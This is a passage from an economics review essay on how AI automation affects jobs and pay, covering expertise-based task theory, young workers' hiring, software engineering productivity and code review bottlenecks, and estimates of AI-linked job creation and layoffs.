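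No database lists the order of tasks in each occupation, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model to work out the order. They found the same patterns in 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had recorded in order, although they could match few of those steps to data on AI use. The results support the idea that neighbouring tasks matter. They don't show that people leave the intermediate steps unchecked, because the data can't reliably distinguish checked from unchecked AI work. The study also doesn't measure the effect on jobs or pay.

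Research on the focus mechanism is less direct. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues, which found that firms' demand for labour falls when average AI exposure is higher. Demand can rise, however, when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers move to the other tasks. This is roughly what Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts, and it can't be seen in an average exposure score. The survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) suggests that AI's effects are often concentrated in a few tasks, since a single task accounts for about 70 per cent of the time a typical user saves.

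The same survey suggests that people don't put all the time they save into their other tasks. AI increased the share of working time that users spend on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. People may also spend saved time on the tasks they like instead of the ones that matter most to the product. Gans shows in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that this can give firms an extra reason to automate enjoyable tasks, because an employer who pays by the hour can't easily stop people from spending too long on them.

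Firms seem to be changing what they ask of workers. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), based on 750 million Chinese job advertisements, finds new combinations of tasks spreading since late 2023. Some advertisements for assembly workers now also ask for documentation, data recording and coordination between departments. This evidence is descriptive, so AI may not be the cause. In the United States, *Unbundling jobs*, by Richardson and Wang, finds that information technology jobs pay more when they involve design and evaluation, and less when they involve maintenance and monitoring. It also finds that employers value certain tasks less than they did before 2022. That fits with AI lowering the value of some tasks within a job, but the timing alone can't separate AI's effect from other changes in the industry since then.

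Researchers know much less about how whole organisations change. Autor wrote in his March 2026 slides that "we know almost nothing about this so far", because both theory and research have concentrated on individual workers. Payroll records can't provide the missing evidence, since a job can change completely while its hours and pay stay the same. Gans wants researchers to test the focus mechanism properly by recording how long people spend on each task before and after their firm adopts AI, and whether the quality of the remaining work improves.

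## Which workers gain and which lose?

Automation can make the remaining work in a job more valuable without helping the people who used to do the whole job. Suppose a house surveyor's hardest task is working out why a wall is damp, and the easiest is typing up the report. If software types the report, the surveyor still needs to understand damp and can spend more of the day diagnosing it. If software diagnoses damp from photographs instead, the job needs someone who can climb a ladder and hold a camera. Far more people can do that, and they will compete with trained surveyors for the work.

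### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, turn this difference into a theory. They rank tasks by the expertise they need, and assume that people can do only tasks at or below their own level and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. The remaining task that needs the most expertise therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

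In their model, machines take over the easier expert tasks first, then move on to harder ones. Pay in an occupation rises with each step, because its workers produce more and nobody new can compete with them. When machines take over the occupation's hardest task, pay drops at once to the level of work that anyone can do, and employment jumps as newcomers move in. This happens even though automation is still partial, with people doing generic tasks such as greeting customers, and even though the model assumes that demand is elastic. Trained workers lose because newcomers no longer need training to compete with them. As with the free machine in the survey market, the drop can't be predicted from the earlier trend.

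In the strict version of the model, removing easy tasks excludes no one, because workers already had to be able to do the hardest task. Employment in the occupation falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. In real jobs, some workers probably would be excluded. A clerk who mostly filed papers and occasionally reconciled accounts may not be able to reconcile accounts all day.

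### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example is two office jobs that computers changed in the same decades. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of their job, record-keeping and price calculations, and still did the counting and stocking. The table shows hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
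|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks went from earning 9 per cent more than accounting clerks to earning 32 per cent less, while the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled.

To test the theory on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity of the words in official task descriptions, so that the measure didn't rely on anyone's opinion of a job. Specialists coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a task that is hard to describe without rare words from a narrow range of subjects probably needs specialist knowledge. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times rarer than "color". The raw index gives some odd results, such as classing "mop" as a specialist word, and Autor and Thompson corrected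 some of these errors with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. They then matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 by meaning, to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when an occupation's expertise requirement rises by one standard deviation, pay rises by 18 per cent and employment falls. The number of tasks has a separate effect. Employment and pay rose in occupations that gained tasks, while employment fell in those that lost them. The effect of automation on workers therefore depends on both how much of a job machines take over and which part.

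Occupations might have changed for reasons unrelated to computers, so Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 task lists to calculate how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. These predicted changes also tracked later changes in pay and employment in the expected directions.

The changes in clerks' jobs and pay have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because demand for their work was saturated. Saturated demand alone should have lowered their pay, but the figures are averages for whoever held the job in each year, so they would rise if firms let the less skilled clerks go, even if nobody got a raise. The evidence from inventory clerks is clearer. The growth of online shopping surely created warehouse jobs, but higher demand alone would have raised pay. For pay to fall while jobs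 nearly tripled, many more people must have been able or willing to do the work.

### Licensed and easily entered work

Most occupations fall between the survey market's two extremes, a fixed workforce and free entry, so a gain brings both higher pay and more jobs. The elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers when pay rises by one per cent, measures where an occupation falls between them.

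Suppose this elasticity is 0.2 in a licensed profession that requires years of training, and 5 in an occupation that people can learn in a few weeks. Machines take over half of the survey work at $10 an hour, while human workers earn $40.

| Type of occupation | Pay, η = 2 | Jobs, η = 2 | Pay, η = 0.5 | Jobs, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | +15% | +3% | −56% | −15% |
| Easily entered | +4% | +21% | −8% | −35% |

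With elastic demand, licensed surveyors get a large raise. In the easily entered occupation, much of the benefit goes to newcomers who now have a better job than before. With inelastic demand, a licensed profession is a bad place to be. People who spent years training for one job can't easily leave it, so they accept much lower pay. (The calculation assumes that people leave an occupation as readily as they enter it.)

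Licensing rules can also protect pay after a job stops requiring expertise. If software can diagnose damp but the law still requires a qualified surveyor, the newcomers in Autor and Thompson's model can't enter the occupation. Surveyors' pay may not fall, and house buyers then pay for training that the job no longer uses.

### Young workers and AI

The best-known evidence on who is losing from AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The data cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and compared workers of different ages within each group.

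Between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 per cent. The study's headline figure is a 16 per cent fall for the young relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. The regression behind it removes any change affecting all of a firm's workers in a given month, so a firm that cut all its hiring equally would not contribute to the figure. Salary trends differed little by age or exposure.

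Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, made the most detailed case against blaming AI. They point out that job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in the study's two main example occupations, software and customer service, had happened by June 2023. Few large firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot in six months.

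They also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, and they explain why young workers would still suffer more. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and fires nobody for a year, its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them as others age out or retire.

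In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, showed that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations whether or not those occupations were sensitive to interest rates. But once the researchers control for changes at each firm, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they now think other causes explain at least some of the earlier decline.

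The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Unlike the earlier 16 per cent figure, this one includes no controls, so the two are not directly comparable. On the new measure, the gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed the headline measure partly for simplicity, but they also found that the estimates with firm controls were sensitive to how they had cleaned the data.

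The revision gives fairly good evidence that over-hiring is not the main explanation. Among young workers, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones during the pandemic boom, up to mid-2020. They have since lost about 30, so the reversal of the boom accounts for less than half of the fall. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. The ageing effect is also a less likely explanation, because a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where young people depend on new hiring to about the same extent whether or not the job is exposed.

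Education is a bigger problem, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed from 18 to 9 per cent. The payroll data can't establish whether the smaller figure is closer to the truth. It would be closer if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but if AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes some of AI's own effect.

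The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 per cent in ADP's payroll data but 2 per cent in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both are above 20 per cent, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

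### Other attempts to find the effect

Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, partly replicates this finding using government records of who works for whom. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates, and finds some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

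Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using the CVs of nearly 62 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, again through slower hiring, while senior employment kept growing. The decline's early start raises the same doubt about timing, and adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides their use of AI. Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, also found falling employment among young workers, but no sign that AI adoption at their workplaces had caused it.

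AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans for office work, especially since 2024, but nobody has measured well by how much. The losers are mostly people who would otherwise have been hired. Young workers already in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data was only 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because more of them found work in less exposed occupations.

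### Do experienced workers gain?

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses Autor and Thompson's theory to argue that AI complements senior workers and replaces junior ones. Davis's reason is that AI can do what people learn from textbooks, but not yet what they learn from experience. On this view, textbook tasks are the hard part of a new graduate's job, so automating them takes away the graduate's expertise. The same tasks are the easy part of a veteran's job, so automating them gives the veteran more time for work that few others can do.

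The evidence on junior workers fits only half of this account. In Autor and Thompson's model, removing the hard tasks from a junior job should lower its pay and open it to more people, so employment should rise. But employment has fallen, and starting pay shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. A simpler explanation is that junior jobs consisted largely of tasks AI can now do, like the job of a lawyer's assistant who only reviews documents, so little human work remains to become more valuable. Alternatively, junior and senior posts could be two ends of a single occupation that has become harder to enter. That would explain the fall in junior employment, but it should also have raised pay.

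Gains for senior workers are hard to find. If AI made their work more valuable, experienced people in exposed occupations should be doing better than those in other occupations. In the August revision, employment of workers aged 35 to 40 grew at almost the same rate in the most and least exposed occupations, and the differences for older groups were too small to be clear. A modest gain does appear where people use AI mostly to help with their own work. A one standard deviation increase in this kind of use is associated with about 2 per cent more employment among workers in their forties.

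Davis's pay data also suggest a small gain for some workers. In occupations where experience adds little to pay, each standard deviation of AI exposure went with pay growth that was 0.28 percentage points slower. Where experience adds the most, greater exposure went with pay growth about 0.2 points faster. Average pay growth across all occupations had risen by 2.2 points since before the pandemic, so AI's part in it looks minor. Average pay can also rise just because firms hire fewer low-paid juniors. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed people who stayed at the same firm, and found that their base pay had grown more slowly in exposed occupations. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are often a large part of senior pay, so some gains could be missing.

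So far, AI has mostly spared experienced workers, but that doesn't show that it complements them. Their position may still improve, though for the less welcome reason that they become scarce. Today's juniors are the seniors of ten years from now, and there will be too few of them if firms keep cutting junior hiring.

### Dividing the saving

Workers are only one of the groups that can benefit when machines make a product cheaper. Automating half of the survey work cuts the cost of producing a survey by $150 at the old wage. If demand is elastic and surveyors are licensed, as in the earlier table, house buyers get $121 of this saving through a lower price and surveyors get $29 through higher pay. If anyone can learn the job in a few weeks, buyers get $142 and surveyors get $8. In both cases, the owners of survey firms gain nothing because the firms compete with each other.

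Owners gain when competition is weak. A survey firm with no rivals could keep the price at $400 and take the whole $150 as profit. If only one company makes the machine, it could charge $38 an hour for a machine that costs $10 an hour to run. It would make a $140 profit on each survey, and buyers would save $10.

This matters even to workers who never expected a share of the saving, because orders grow when surveys get cheaper, and any saving that the machine's maker keeps doesn't lower their price. With η at 2 and free entry at the old wage, the same machine raises employment by 28 per cent if it rents for $10 an hour and reduces it by 47 per cent if it rents for $38.

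### The threat of replacement

A machine can also affect pay without doing any work. Suppose a surveyor who knows one firm's clients and systems brings in $80 an hour there, after the firm pays for the machines that do the other tasks. The surveyor could earn $40 an hour elsewhere. At any wage between $40 and $80, both sides are better off if the surveyor stays. If they split the difference, the surveyor earns $60 and the firm keeps $20.

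Suppose a machine then becomes available that can do the surveyor's remaining tasks, but less well. If using it would leave the firm with $15 an hour, the firm can't credibly threaten to switch, because it already keeps $20. If a better version would leave the firm with $30, the firm has no reason to pay the surveyor more than $50. The surveyor is still worth more than the machine and keeps the job, but takes a pay cut of at least $10 an hour. The surveyor loses the job only if the machine would leave the firm with more than $40.

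Automation can therefore strengthen and then weaken the same worker's position, as it did in the four-task job. A machine that could do the last task limits the surveyor's share even before the machine is good enough to use. Competition from other employers gives the surveyor some protection, but less once those employers can buy the same machine.

In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) describes a different harm to people who keep their jobs. In the model, workers care about producing something useful and about knowing that it depends on them. A credible machine alternative weakens the second of these, even if the firm never uses it. Suppose a surveyor would do the job for $40 an hour when nobody else could, but wants $43 once a machine could do it too. The firm pays the extra $3 if wages adjust fully; otherwise the surveyor bears some of the loss. This effect pushes pay up, the opposite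 of the bargaining effect, and the higher cost of human work gives the firm another reason to automate.

Gans adds that a developer can profit from this by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it. The demonstration makes human work less meaningful and more expensive, which creates demand for the machine. Unlike a better machine, publicity alone makes the human job worse without improving the product. This result is theoretical, and it is still unclear how much pay workers would give up to feel needed.

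## What has happened in software, where AI does the most?

Software engineers adopted AI earlier than almost any other occupation and use it more heavily, so their job market is the closest thing to a test of the argument. For engineers to gain, AI has to speed up coding, the extra code has to become finished software, and the software has to get cheaper or better. Customers then have to want more of it, and firms have to meet that demand by hiring more engineers or paying them better. AI has clearly sped up coding, but the evidence on the later steps is mixed.

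### Faster coding

Engineers save their work in small steps called commits. When a change is ready, they submit it as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is added to the product. A release is a version that goes out to users. AI coding assistants suggest code while an engineer types, and newer agents write whole changes from an instruction.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of about 300 million work events, such as code changes, task updates and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared the change at each firm after it adopted AI tools with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. Adoption dates differed partly because security and legal approval takes longer at some firms than at others. Assistants raised commits by 9 per cent and had no clear effect on lines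 of code or pull requests. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

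Developers' own use of AI explains only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI users were producing about 46 per cent more by April 2026. The rest affected all developers at the same time, and could reflect better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The gain was about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and larger for those who had used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may simply use more AI. Output rose by 44 per cent in newer parts of the codebase, but by only 12 per cent in parts that predate 2022, too little to distinguish from zero. This may help explain why AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower in a 2025 experiment, since they were working on mature projects.

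The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues did not measure how much the added code accomplished.

The largest estimates come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The paper studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

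| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180 per cent increase in commits is far above the 20 per cent that Chen and Stratton found for agents, partly because the larger figure describes people who adopted every generation of tool. People may also start using an AI tool just as they begin an ambitious project, which would inflate the tool's estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on recent activity.

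### From code to finished software

In the same data, developers wrote 17 times as much code but published only 30 per cent more releases. Chen and Stratton found an even weaker link inside firms. They used firms' work-tracking software to count the tasks and projects that engineers completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by enough to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The average size of a task, measured by a machine-learning prediction of how long it would take an engineer, did not change, so there was no sign that the counts understated the gain because tasks had become bigger.

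Much of the delay is in code review. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which people left written comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely but does not rule out flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

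### What the bottleneck does for reviewers

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, σ, is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. The standard formula shows what this means. If code and review start with equal weight, then

finished software = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³]^(−1/3)

where each quantity is relative to its old level and the exponent −3 comes from (σ − 1)/σ. If AI doubles the amount of code and engineers spend the same hours on review, the firm finishes about 21 per cent more software. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. But once the code has doubled, an extra hour of review adds 2.2 times as much finished software as it used to. The firm may have to cut its price to sell the extra software, but an hour of review still becomes more valuable if the elasticity of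 demand is above 0.25, which is a low bar.

So a shortage of review limits output and makes reviewers more valuable. Firms would compete to hire reviewers if reviewing were a separate profession, but engineers mostly review each other's code. Because AI has freed some of the time they used to spend writing code, a firm can move them to reviewing without hiring anyone. It can also use AI to review code, which removes the shortage that made people's review time valuable. And if its output has grown by only a few per cent, it has little extra revenue to fund expansion.

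### Will people keep deciding and delivering?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that the human bottlenecks in software will last. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has tested and will answer for. AI speeds up the execution, but writing code was never most of the job for many engineers. They cite a 2019 paper reporting that developers spend 9 to 61 per cent of their time on it, depending on the study. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has already taken over most of what it can, so even instant and perfect execution would change little now.

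Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why the rest is hard to automate. Engineers need a deep understanding of the code, the business and its users to make good decisions, and someone has to be accountable when the product fails. They accept that AI will take over more decisions. But once any firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, so they expect people to move on to harder decisions.

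American job statistics offer some support. They separate computer programmers, who mostly write code, from software developers, who handle more of the development process. Programming jobs have been declining for decades and pay much less than developer jobs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) reproduces official figures showing 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 developers in 2025.

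The AI laboratories' experience is harder to reconcile with the theory. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who have described how much of their code AI writes. Imas expects reorganisation and better tools to ease the bottlenecks fairly soon. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, covered by Infobae, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. That figure alone is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because writing code is execution and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

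But in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a project, even under human supervision, involves deciding what to do. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the rise is steep. Delivery is changing too. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI already reviews more pull requests than people do.

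Narayanan and Kapoor answer that law and professional norms can keep people accountable even if AI could do the work. This may well keep people involved, but it doesn't guarantee many jobs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, and one person can take responsibility for a lot of code that way.

### Is software getting cheaper, and do people want more?

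AI has been a cheap way to write code so far. The company in He and colleagues' study spent $856 per developer on its main AI tool in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's pay, though it excludes the time people spend on review. Spending per developer was $42 in July 2025, and the cost of AI per pull request has risen more than tenfold since then.

Bessen (2026) examines the whole American software industry in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so the industry has needed more developers. Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough for rising productivity to add jobs, as it has been for decades.

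Bessen calls the recent figures preliminary, and AI is not the only possible cause of the faster growth. Many software firms overhired during the pandemic, and output per developer would have risen when they stopped, even without AI. Lower prices may not have caused the growth in output either, since businesses might have wanted more software anyway.

In consumer software, more supply has not yet led to more use. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's phone app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, strongly in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attract hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

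Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have plenty of work that software could take over. That is plausible, and most software engineers work at firms that don't sell software. But Demirer and colleagues' data don't cover software that firms build for themselves, so they can't be used to tell whether use of that software has grown.

Demand can also grow because people's standards rise. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a software developer wrote that colleagues think their company's search engine has got worse. The developer said it works as well as it ever did, but colleagues now expect any search box to understand what they mean. Meeting that expectation takes more engineering, even though the company still has only one search engine.

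### Employment and hiring

Bessen reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. The official figure of 1.69 million for 2025 comes from a survey of employers, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show a trend.

However, employment growth has slowed. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses a monthly household survey to follow a broader group of coding occupations. Employment in these occupations grew by almost 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since. Coder employment has stopped growing in industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce.

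Some of those industries may have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, so Crane and Soto also compared coders with other workers in the same industries. They estimate that coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have otherwise. If AI helps a software firm sell more and hire more people of every kind, as the argument predicts, this comparison removes that gain and counts only the shift away from coders. But growth also slowed in the unadjusted data, so any such gain has been too small to keep coder employment growing at its old pace.

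Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence on whether AI itself changes hiring. They studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub to manage their code. Before GitHub launched Copilot, its AI coding assistant, for businesses in January 2023, it had already set a date to review each firm's contract, and it could use the reviews to sell Copilot. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Software teams were already growing at firms that went on to adopt, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would be misleading.

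Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff fell by 36 per cent within a year, mainly in jobs that involve a lot of coding, and junior hiring fell most. Raymond and Dillon detected no change in departures. The reviews also didn't affect the hiring of accountants or financial analysts, whose work Copilot doesn't do.

This is surprising, because a single firm that becomes more productive should find it easier to expand than the whole market does. But the margin of error is wide, from a 3 per cent fall in hiring to a 65 per cent fall. If technical staff turn over at the average rate for these firms, cutting hiring by the central estimate of 36 per cent for a full year would reduce their number by about a tenth. Raymond and Dillon detected no change in technical headcount after 12 months, so the cut may have come late in the year or been smaller than the central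 estimate. The results also mostly concern the assistants of 2023 and 2024, not agents.

For agents, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in firms' total staff, but they are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8 per cent in the number of engineers.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies have attributed many layoffs to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined such stories about software engineers and found another explanation each time. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. It made 150 of those cuts across many roles in its augmented reality division, whereas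 AI would presumably have affected programmers throughout the company. In May the press linked Intuit's 3,000 job cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for layoffs affecting 46 of about 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to report automation. In public, though, companies seem more inclined to exaggerate AI's role. In one survey, 59 per cent of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive it better than financial trouble.

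In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2 per cent had made large job cuts because of AI they had already put to use, while 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the gap as a sign that executives believe the hype. But people laid off because a manager expects AI to replace them have still lost their jobs because of AI, even if the manager turns out to be wrong.

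Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI has led to job losses at firms such as Chegg, which sold homework help, by taking away their customers, much as smartphones took customers from bank branches. AI seems to reduce employment mainly by slowing hiring, so a lack of layoffs actually caused by AI is weak evidence that it has had no effect.

### Vacancies and pay

Job advertisements for software developers have recovered somewhat but remain well below their pre-pandemic level. On an index where February 2020 is 100, they stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, up from 66 in early February 2025, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that software advertisements had grown by almost 15 per cent since late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by 7 per cent.

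Senior roles accounted for 69.3 per cent of software job advertisements in early 2026 and 71 per cent of the growth in the year to May, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm. The two shares are almost the same, so the growth was only slightly tilted towards senior roles, though Indeed Hiring Lab took the 71 per cent as a sign that demand is growing for experienced people. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the growth.

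More recent figures from technology companies are weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that these companies' engineering vacancies worldwide grew by 29 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, but by only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. Employment can reach a record despite such a fall in hiring if fewer engineers change jobs.

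Product managers, who decide what a software team should build, have done better. Their vacancies are the highest in nearly four years, and their share of hiring across five core technology roles has risen from 16 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding has become more important, but it also suggests that some of the benefit is going to people who are not engineers.

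Much less is known about pay. Raymond and Dillon list wages among the open questions. The payroll study of young workers reports slower growth in base pay for all exposed occupations combined, so that result can't show how engineers' pay has changed.

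## How much of the recent hiring linked to AI does the argument explain?

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026, estimates that AI has so far created around a million jobs in the United States, about five times the 200,000 or so layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since mid-2023. The estimate includes electricians who wire data centres and engineers who build AI models. They would be in demand even if AI had not yet made any lawyers more productive, so the estimate alone does not confirm that partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable.

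### How The Economist reached a million

The estimate appears to be the sum of two comparisons, which together come to 1.05 million jobs. The Economist tracked five industries at the centre of the data-centre boom, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing. Since 2023 they have added about 320,000 more jobs than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. It also tracked the professional occupations closest to AI, such as engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. Since 2022 these have added about 730,000 more jobs than if they had grown in line with professional employment as a whole.

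Comparing hiring with its trend attributes all of the excess to AI, but The Economist accepts that AI did not create all of these jobs. Some of the electricians are upgrading the power grid or building other factories. The estimate for technical professions may also be too high because its benchmark is hiring in other professions, which AI may have slowed. If AI lowers growth in those professions by one percentage point, the estimate rises by 10,000 jobs for every million people in technical work, even if technical hiring has not changed.

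Comparing the million jobs with 200,000 layoffs also makes AI's effect on employment look too favorable, because a count of layoffs leaves out slower hiring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) warns against adding up such announcements at all.

The Economist also reports that since January 2023 customer service has lost about a tenth of its jobs, and secretaries and administrative assistants around 15 per cent of theirs. Each group has very roughly two to three million jobs, depending on the survey, so the losses total between 500,000 and 750,000. AI did not cause all of them, since secretarial work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. But an estimate that attributes every extra job in the growing occupations to AI should also attribute these losses to it, which leaves a net gain of a few hundred thousand jobs at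 most.

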